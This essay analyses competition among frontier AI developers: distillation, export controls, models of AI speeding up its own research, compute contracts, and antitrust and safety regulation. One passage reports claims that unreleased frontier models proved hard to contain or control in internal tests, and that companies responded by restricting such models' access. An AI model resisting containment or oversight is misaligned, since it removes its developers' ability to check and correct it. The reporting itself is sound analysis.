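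Alibaba fits this model fairly well because it publishes its Qwen models and charges for running them on its cloud. The model explains free downloads less well when other companies can host the same file without paying the developer. Korinek and Vipra's explanation of Llama, that Meta had no model sales to lose, works better in that case. Meta published Llama's parameters through 2025 but kept those of its newer model, Muse Spark, private in 2026. OpenAI has kept its best models closed while publishing weaker ones. These choices make sense for a company with sales to protect.

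### Whether followers can keep up

The leaders' compute budgets are growing three- to fourfold a year, and Chinese developers have far less revenue to pay for a similar expansion. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The lag grows more slowly than the compute gap. In the formula above, with algorithms improving tenfold a year, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would be 7.5 months ahead, and a leader with 40 times as much would be 12 months ahead. The lag would also be 12 months with a tenfold gap if the follower's compute stopped growing. Restrictions that stop a follower from expanding its compute can therefore set it back as much as a quadrupling of the leader's advantage.

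American developers are trying to block distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic said that nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude looked like distillation attempts, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Yam News' *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. The safeguards seem to be having some effect. Z.ai has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to better protection against distillation.

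Blocking distillation works only if most leading developers do it. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's become harder to use (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A company that sells answers to millions of customers will also have trouble telling which of them are using those answers to train a competing model.

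The US government has meanwhile restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad. Export controls already limited which chips these companies could buy, but they could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November, supplying American chips to an overseas data centre has required a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Existing operators have 90 days to apply. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat R1's training run, and newer models need more computing power.

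Moonshot is particularly exposed to losing overseas compute because it rents its training compute and has preferred foreign suppliers. It released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or longer if it lost all overseas compute. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Yam News reports that Moonshot has already rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips, so a complete loss of capacity is the worst case.

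Longer waits between releases would widen the gap even if each new model were no further behind at release than the last. Kimi K3 was about three months behind at release. If Moonshot published a model like that every six months and nothing in between, its lag would grow from three months to nine before each new release, and average six. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to 15 months and average nine. In practice, smaller updates such as K3.1 Pro shorten the wait, and other developers may release something better in the meantime.

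Followers also need money to continue. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert sees the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability. Closed models keep gaining more valuable uses, and revenue from those uses pays for the next round of training. A follower that earns little has to rely on investors, a government or another business.

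Amazon has another business and ready access to American chips. Even if Chinese developers published nothing more, with Ergo the best new open-weight model would still be about six months behind the frontier. Amazon could decide for its own reasons whether to release the next one.

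## What could make a lead permanent

So far, leaders have lost their advantage because their methods leak out and matching an old model gets cheaper every year. A leader might keep its advantage if AI did most of its research. A better model would then help the company build the next one, and each advance might come sooner than the last. A leader could also tie up the chips, data centres and customers that its rivals need.

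### When AI speeds up its own improvement

Growth economists use a simple equation for this kind of feedback. If A is a developer's AI capability,

dA/dt = cA^φ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises, c reflects the developer's compute and staff, and φ measures how far present capability affects further progress. The value of φ rises if AI does more of the research and falls if the remaining problems get harder once developers have solved the easy ones.

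Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cA^(φ−1). Suppose a leader has capability L and a follower with the same resources has capability F. The ratio L/F then grows at the difference between their two rates:

c × (L^(φ−1) − F^(φ−1))

If φ is below 1, the leader's capability grows at a slower percentage rate than the follower's, so the ratio between them shrinks. If φ is exactly 1, both grow at the same rate and the ratio stays constant. If φ is above 1, the leader's capability grows faster and the ratio increases.

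The table shows the ratio for a follower that is three months behind. In each row, the leader's capability starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year.

| φ | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.72 |

With φ at 1.5, the equation gives infinite capability after about 2.9 years. That cannot happen, so something would have to slow progress before then.

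The follower stays three months behind in every cell of the table because progress in the model depends on a developer's current capability, not on the date. A follower that reaches the leader's January level in April therefore repeats the leader's path three months late. But the same lag can mean a much larger gap in capability when progress is fast. If capability doubles every d months, a leader that is m months ahead is 2^(m/d) times as capable as the follower. With a three-month lead, that ratio is 1.19 if capability doubles yearly and 2.83 if it doubles every two months. With a six-month lead, the ratios are 1.41 and 8.

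The value of φ also depends on how one measures capability. A test score that rises by ten points a year and a quantity that doubles every year may describe the same progress, but φ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. An estimate of φ therefore means little without a stated scale, while the lag in months is the same on any scale.

### How fast followers would have to copy

The equation so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Spillovers add a second term to the follower's progress:

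dF/dt = cF^φ + σ(L − F)

where σ is the rate at which the follower closes the gap by copying. If φ is 1, any steady copying eventually closes it. If φ is above 1, a small lead still shrinks unless

(φ − 1) × g > σ

where g is the leader's growth rate. With φ at 1.5, copying must be fast enough to close half of a gap in less than twice the time the leader takes to double its capability. A leader that doubles its capability every year gives followers 24 months to do this. One that doubles it every two months gives them four, and a new training run alone might take three.

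Developers currently copy each other fast enough that a leader loses much of its lead within a year. But leaders have become more careful about what they reveal. When the evaluator METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

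A follower can also benefit from a leader's AI without learning how it works, by renting the leader's public model as a research assistant. This helps only if the leader sells its best model and is willing to serve the follower.

### How much research AI already does

The leading companies already use AI for most of their programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged by May 2026, according to 龙 (Long)'s Wallstreetcn article *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*.

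AI's share of research is smaller and harder to define. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in September (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

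Eight times as much code does not mean research goes eight times as fast. If coding takes a share s of the work and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding is half of the work, making it eight times faster speeds up the whole job only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would at most double the speed. Thomas Kwa of METR, whose colleagues do not all share his assumptions, points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can also raise code output only by a limited amount. In this example, code output could at most double. An eightfold increase in code output therefore suggests that AI also sped up other work, or that engineers now write a lot of code that was not worth writing before.

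METR's study is the best attempt so far to measure how much AI help speeds up AI progress. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

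The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. Even clear evidence that speed had doubled would not prove that φ is above 1. A useful tool can raise a company's speed once, which increases c, and rivals can adopt similar tools. A lead widens without limit only if each improvement in AI keeps making further improvement faster.

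### Whether AI can choose experiments

Much of AI research is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. In each of its eight tasks, a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each attempt gets one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

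The main score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain result and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

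At that rate, a follower whose AI researcher is three months behind gets half as much out of each hour of computing as the leader does. If the follower also has a tenth of the leader's compute, it works as though it had a twentieth. This is probably the clearest way automated research could strengthen a lead.

But the models' final results have improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' final scores, and ignoring the compute used, their performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with little compute, but not at going far beyond it.

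Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new component in any of them, or in the human submissions. A 40-hour task on one chip may not require invention. The tasks also gave quick, reliable feedback, which frontier research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

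Models seem worse at choosing research problems than at choosing experiments. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Random guessing would score 50%, and the test had only 92 pairs.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which estimates when AI could surpass people. The estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skill grows as fast in real frontier research as it does in their tests.

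### Models that companies keep to themselves

A leader gains most from automated research if its rivals cannot use the same AI. In November, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). One was the research version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

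If the companies kept their best models internal, followers could not distil them, rent them or study their answers, and the public gap would understate the real gap even more than it does now. With capability doubling every two months, adding three months of private use to a three-month public gap would raise the leader's advantage from 2.83 times to 8 times.

Because both leading companies have such models, this would widen their lead over everyone else more than it would widen the gap between the two. The size of the internal advantage is also uncertain, because the description "far more powerful" comes from anonymous sources rather than a test.

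The models are hard to use freely even inside the companies. Mills' sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A company that cannot trust a model has to check its work and limit its access to computers, which slows the research the model was meant to speed up. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

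### What could hold the loop back

Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments. Developers could run so many of these researchers that the available chips could handle only a small share of their experiments, and progress would then depend on the supply of computing power. TasteVal suggests that better experiments can partly make up for scarce computing power, but it does not test the very large training runs that developers use to confirm an idea.

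The growth of compute may slow, because OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep raising their share of the world's total for long. Epoch AI estimates that once their share stops rising, sustaining fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

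A shortage of compute would weaken the feedback loop, but it would not necessarily help followers catch up. If chips limit progress and every developer has capable AI researchers, the developer with the most chips has the advantage, so the field could stay concentrated even without runaway progress.

Harder problems would slow a leader more reliably, because a developer at the frontier has to find new ideas while a follower can focus on ones that have already worked. If AI is better at refining known methods than at inventing new ones, as the TasteVal submissions suggest, automated research might help followers at least as much as leaders.

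Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that most tests overstate AI's ability to do research because they use tasks with easily checked answers. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Results like this can go out of date within months, so it matters that they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

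They also expect the pace at which AI changes society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI capability. In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials still take years. A developer whose model is suddenly eight times as capable would not earn eight times as much if its customers needed years to reorganise their work, and its rivals could use those years to catch up. This delay protects rivals less when the leader is the main user of its own AI for research, because an AI laboratory can change its methods faster than a hospital can.

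### Long contracts for compute

A developer that has already reserved scarce chips and data centres can keep expanding while its rivals wait. Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum payments at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and about $45 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity.

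These contracts are too small to corner the market. Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, while the industry's annual spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion. The figures are not fully comparable, but they suggest most new capacity is still available to others.

Falling demand could turn the contracts from an advantage into a burden. The $70.7 billion is equal to 87% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October, but most of its customers can leave at short notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June. The company is trying to move them to multi-year deals with minimum payments by offering lower prices. If its growth stalled, it might have to cut research to pay for capacity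 it did not need, and its suppliers might be able to offer its rivals cheap chips.

Better chips would have a similar effect. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much compute after three years. A company that committed early at a fixed price could pay more per calculation than a follower that waited.

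### Suppliers that are also rivals

Vertical integration means one company works at several steps of the supply chain, as Google does when it designs chips, runs data centres and sells AI models. Korinek and Vipra treat it as one of two main concerns for competition in AI, alongside the risk that the market tips to one firm. An integrated company could refuse to supply a competing developer, charge it more, or make it wait. According to Forlini, Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers could learn about its business and computing needs and use that knowledge against it.

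But refusing to supply a rival is expensive. Suppose a cloud company earns $5 billion in profit by renting chips to a competing developer. If it refuses, it loses that $5 billion, and its own AI business gains $20 billion only if the developer cannot find chips elsewhere. It should refuse only if the chance of that exceeds one in four. With several large clouds to choose from, the chance is usually low, but a general shortage of chips raises it.

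By contrast, Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed between May and October 2026 to supply a competitor, Anthropic, with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini. SpaceX now owns xAI, which had been racing to build its own frontier model. The first data centre in the deal, Colossus 1, held about 300,000 H100 equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

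Cloud companies that have invested in Anthropic share in its success but have little formal control over it. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board. These cloud companies profit when Anthropic wins customers, even from their own models, so they have less reason to deny it compute.

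Cloud companies influence Anthropic more through the chips they provide than through the shares they own. To reduce this influence, Anthropic has built software that divides its work among different makers' chips. It is also leasing equipment for data centres under its own control, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. These steps would make it harder for any one supplier to hold Anthropic back, but they would not help smaller developers, which cannot afford several suppliers, let alone their own data centres.

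### Default placement

A company that owns widely used software can make its own AI the default. Google can put its Gemini models in its search engine and phone software, Microsoft can add an assistant to its office programs, and xAI's models are available on Musk's social network X. Many people never change a default, so the company gains users who have not compared its AI with others, and the same inertia helps to keep them.

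Defaults have not decided the race so far. Anthropic owns no popular operating system, search engine or office suite, yet it overtook OpenAI in revenue. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Such customers have good reason to compare suppliers. Google has some of the most valuable default positions in the world, but it still trailed both companies in programming agents in the spring.

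Defaults are likely to matter more for everyday consumer uses, where an adequate model is enough. Even there, the advantage belongs to the owner of the software, which can replace the model behind an assistant without users having to learn anything new. A developer that relies on another company to make its model the default can lose millions of users in one contract negotiation.

### Revenue that pays for the next model

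Revenue from one model pays for the compute to build the next. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calls this loop a flywheel. In Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

Whether the flywheel widens a lead depends on how much extra revenue the extra spending brings. Suppose one developer earns twice as much as its rival and therefore spends twice as much on its next model. The gap grows if that model earns three times as much as the rival's, but shrinks if it earns only 1.5 times as much, even though the larger developer still has the better model. Scaling laws make a shrinking gap more likely because each doubling of compute improves a model less than the last, but customers' strong preference for quality makes a growing gap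 more likely.

In the largest test of the flywheel so far, Anthropic overtook OpenAI from far behind, with investors paying for much of the compute that Anthropic's sales could not cover. A follower can therefore buy compute before it has the revenue to pay for it, if investors expect that revenue to come later.

That route may be harder for the next follower, because the leaders can now pay for more of their own growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs fell relative to its revenue. Anthropic's explanation is that sales grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had reserved in advance.

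A price war could still stop the flywheel. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If it had charged half as much and sold the same amount, compute would have used up almost all of its revenue, leaving little for staff and other costs. Open-weight models make such a fall in prices more likely.

Keeping the strongest models internal would also slow the flywheel, because the company would have to pay for new models with sales of older ones, which competitors could soon match. Some of the people who spoke to Mills suggested a compromise in which companies sell products for business, science and mathematics without giving customers direct access to the models behind them. A leader could then profit from its best model while giving rivals much less to copy.

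## What governments can change

Developing frontier models costs billions of dollars a year, and competition authorities cannot lower that cost. Governments have more influence over the other causes of concentration, such as takeovers, developers' dependence on a few suppliers, and customers' reluctance to switch. They can also pay for computing power. Any safety rules they adopt may make it harder for new developers to enter the market.

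### Partnerships with cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to disclose the terms of their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $8 billion, and Google's investment in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. The developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services.

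FTC staff thought the deals could leave other developers short of compute and engineers, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies inside information for building competing products. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, partly dissented from the decision to publish.

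The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the European Commission asked whether such deals counted as mergers, but stopped none of them.

| Deal | Authority | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | European Commission | June 2024 | Not a merger, since Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | CMA | September 2024 | A merger, but not one likely to harm competition |
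| Microsoft and Inflection AI | European Commission | September 2024 | A merger, but one the Commission had no power to review |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA | September 2024 | Too small in the UK to review |
| Google and Anthropic | CMA | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence but had not gained control |

Whether a cloud company controls an AI developer is a poor test of the danger to competition, because the company can hold back a developer it does not control by delivering chips late during a shortage. Merger law offers little remedy for such delays unless the cloud company also buys the developer.

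### Hiring deals that resemble takeovers

Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a "reverse acquihire", in which a company hires most of a start-up's staff and licenses its technology but does not buy the start-up. According to the think tank American Action Forum, Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, so the deal had roughly the same effect on staff, technology and investors as a takeover.

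US companies must notify the authorities before completing a merger worth more than $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that this duty applies to purchases of "assets or stock". A company that hires people and takes out a licence can argue that it has bought neither.

The FTC can still investigate a deal that nobody reported, but Ferguson told MLex (2026) that completed deals can be difficult to unwind. He said the agency was getting better at learning of such deals early and was studying whether its existing powers were enough. The FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

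The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured a much larger deal of this type to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, another designer of AI chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the deal's value at $17 billion, though other reports put it at $20 billion.

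Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, is an ordinary acquisition. The Justice Department is examining whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Many of the companies that share models there are Nvidia customers, and some design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

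Merger law could be a strong tool in the chip market. If two competitors with market shares of a and b percent merge, the concentration index rises by 2ab. The guidelines that US agencies adopted in 2023 presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Nvidia has 86% of AI chip supply, so if it bought a competitor with only 0.6%, the index would rise by 103. The presumption helps only if the authorities hear about the deal and can treat it as a merger.

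Blocking deals would achieve less among model developers. Ferguson called the language-model market "so competitive right now" and said it was hard to tell whether a buyer wanted to use a start-up's technology or suppress it. Stopping the Inflection deal would have preserved one more company, but that company would still have needed money to build its next model.

### Rules on switching and data sharing

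Merger control affects who owns the firms in a market. Rules on switching reduce what customers lose when they move to another supplier, which addresses user inertia without changing ownership.

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission brought Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. They are the first cloud services the law has covered. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, reports that Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The law will require both companies to give users continuous, real-time access to their data so that users can move it elsewhere, and to let users switch between software services on the two clouds.

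The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cited high switching costs and described AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor in choosing a cloud service. Neither company's service had met the law's usual numerical thresholds. Cloud companies mostly sell through contracts with businesses, which makes their individual users difficult to count, so the Commission had to investigate for a year instead.

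Suppose a business pays $1 million a year for cloud services and could save 15% by moving, but the move would cost $400,000. The business would recover that cost in 32 months. If new rules halved the cost of moving, it would take 16 months, and many more businesses would consider it. The duties may turn out to be narrower than that. Kirkwood points out that legislators wrote few of the law's other provisions with cloud services in mind, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law suits these services. Easier switching also would not fix a shortage of chips, which affects AI developers most.

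The CMA concluded in 2025 that competition in cloud services was "not working well" and pointed to further investigations of AWS and Microsoft, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. Those investigations would decide whether the companies have "strategic market status", which lets the CMA write rules for a particular firm. In October 2026, the CMA proposed that status for Microsoft's business software. It cited barriers to switching and is also looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*). The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026).

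The FTC is investigating similar conduct in the United States. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that the agency has asked at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors about licences that make it harder to use Windows and Office on other clouds. Its earlier questions to Microsoft reflected a concern that the company had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. The FTC had not reached a decision by February 2026.

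Easier switching could help a firm with a slightly better model win customers from all its rivals faster, because customer inertia protects small suppliers as well as large ones. Easier switching also puts more of the market at stake in each race, and in Tullock's contest, spending rises in proportion to the prize.

Governments could weaken data feedback by requiring developers to share data with competitors. In the earlier example of a leader with 100 million conversations and a follower with 10 million, receiving the leader's data would cut the follower's error rate from 31.6% to 9.5%. But a developer that must share its data has less reason to collect it, and users may not want a second company to read their conversations.

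The Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share some search data with competing search engines. The data duty for cloud services is more limited. It lets customers move their own data but gives competitors no right to other customers' data. If usage data does little to improve AI, as Korinek and Vipra believe, a broader duty would do little for competition at the frontier.

### Public computing

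Governments can also reduce the gap between companies and universities directly by buying chips. In January 2023 a US task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing time, data and technical help. For comparison, Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every three and a half weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The National Science Foundation began a pilot of the resource in January 2024, using computing time and other resources from federal agencies and companies.

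The European Union's "AI factories" are supercomputing centres with support staff, open to start-ups as well as researchers. In 2025 the Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five much larger "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At current construction costs, that sum would pay for about 0.6 gigawatts of capacity, a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The table compares individual machines with OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents at that date. The university figure comes from Klyman and colleagues. Each GH200 chip counts as one H100 because it contains a processor of the same generation.

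| Computing resource | AI chips | Time OpenAI would need to do a year of its work |
|---|---|---|
| University of Texas at Austin, 2024 purchase | 600 | 3 hours |
| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 27 hours |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | 5 days |
| One planned European gigafactory | about 100,000 | 3 weeks or more |
| Colossus 1, a single company data centre | about 300,000 | 9 weeks |

Researchers can do much useful work on the smaller machines. If the 600 chips in Texas ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could repeat GPT-3's training in about two weeks and DeepSeek-R1's in about six months. JUPITER could repeat R1's training in five days. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed far less computing power. Researchers can also use machines of this size to study how open-weight models work internally, test companies' claims and train many small models to compare methods.

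Hundreds of projects share each public machine, so each team gets only a fraction of it. Universities still cannot confirm that a method works at the scale of a current frontier model, or run the many large experiments that come before a final training run. More chips would also not close the pay gap between universities and companies.

Public computing does little to reduce concentration in the market for frontier models, because its users rarely sell a competing model and the cost of developing one stays the same. It does more to spread knowledge, because academics publish their findings and small developers can use them. Large companies can use them too, however, and have more compute to exploit them. The stronger reason to fund public computing is that it supports work no company has a reason to fund, including independent checks on the companies.

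### Whether safety rules keep out small firms

A safety rule can add a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose risk assessments, outside tests and reports cost $10 million a year. That would be about 0.01% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, but about 14% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. MiniMax might have to give up a project to pay for it.

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that regulation can favor large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% just after enforcement began in 2018, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Small suppliers lost the most ground to Google. The effect faded within the year, however, and advertising software is only loosely comparable to AI models.

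Governments usually respond by exempting small developers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its strictest requirements only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a single training run at these compute thresholds would cost about $140 million and $14 million, respectively.

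Compliance is a small expense for a firm above the California threshold. Compliance costs of $10 million would add less than 0.1% to the $12 billion a year that Anthropic spends on compute for research and other internal uses, which would hardly change how many frontier firms the market can support. Delays could matter far more, because a typical frontier model loses half its market share within twelve weeks. A three-month wait for approval could use up much of a new developer's best sales period, while an established firm could keep selling its older models.

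Some delays can help companies that are behind. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to the leaders first, and a competitor three months behind might use that time to catch up.

Exemptions can also miss dangerous models, because a small firm can build one. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by the estimate above, so it falls below both thresholds. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators could lower the thresholds as that happens, but they would then cover many of the small developers they meant to spare. They could instead base the duties on what a model can do, though every developer would then have to pay for at least some testing.

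Applying rules only to developers above a threshold mostly resolves the concern that regulation keeps new companies out, at least for now. Regulatory capture is still possible, because large developers can lobby for expensive procedures that they already follow, and a legislature can set the threshold too low.

### More rivals or fewer

Governments that worry about both monopoly and safety have a harder problem, because a policy that helps with one may make the other worse. In the table, the prices come from the Cournot model and the other columns from Gan's model of the race.

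| Frontier developers | Price (cost of serving a customer = 1) | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | about 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.33 | under 15 months | 81% |

Going from two developers to four cuts the price by a third and raises the risk by 28 percentage points. The risk figures assume a pessimistic scenario, and someone who thinks the risk is far lower could reasonably prefer four developers. The price figures are no more reliable, because they assume identical products. The direction of both effects is more reliable than their size.

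A small number of firms is also easier to inspect. METR has six evaluators at Anthropic. Placing six at each of the five American developers that signed the White House Accord would take 30 evaluators, while covering all 47 language-model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026 would take 282. Five chief executives can also reach an agreement more easily than 47.

But a government may find it hard to restrain a company it cannot do without. A Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing, according to Kirkwood. If one or two AI developers became as essential, a regulator could hardly threaten to suspend them, and they would have a lot of money for lobbying. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could do any intellectual work, the market for foundation models would be the entire economy, and the firms controlling it would gain unprecedented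 economic and political power. They therefore see competition policy as a way to limit that power, as well as to keep prices down.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have already asked the US government for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can coordinate a slowdown for the sake of safety. FTC Chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

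Companies that agree to hold back better products face a legal problem because they look much like a cartel restricting its output, whatever their motives. But a broad antitrust exemption would let the companies write the terms themselves, and talks about the pace of research could easily turn into talks about prices or hiring. A narrower exemption could cover safety tests and limits on development, include a public agency in the talks, and expire unless Congress renewed it. If a law set the limit for every developer, the companies wouldn't need an exemption.

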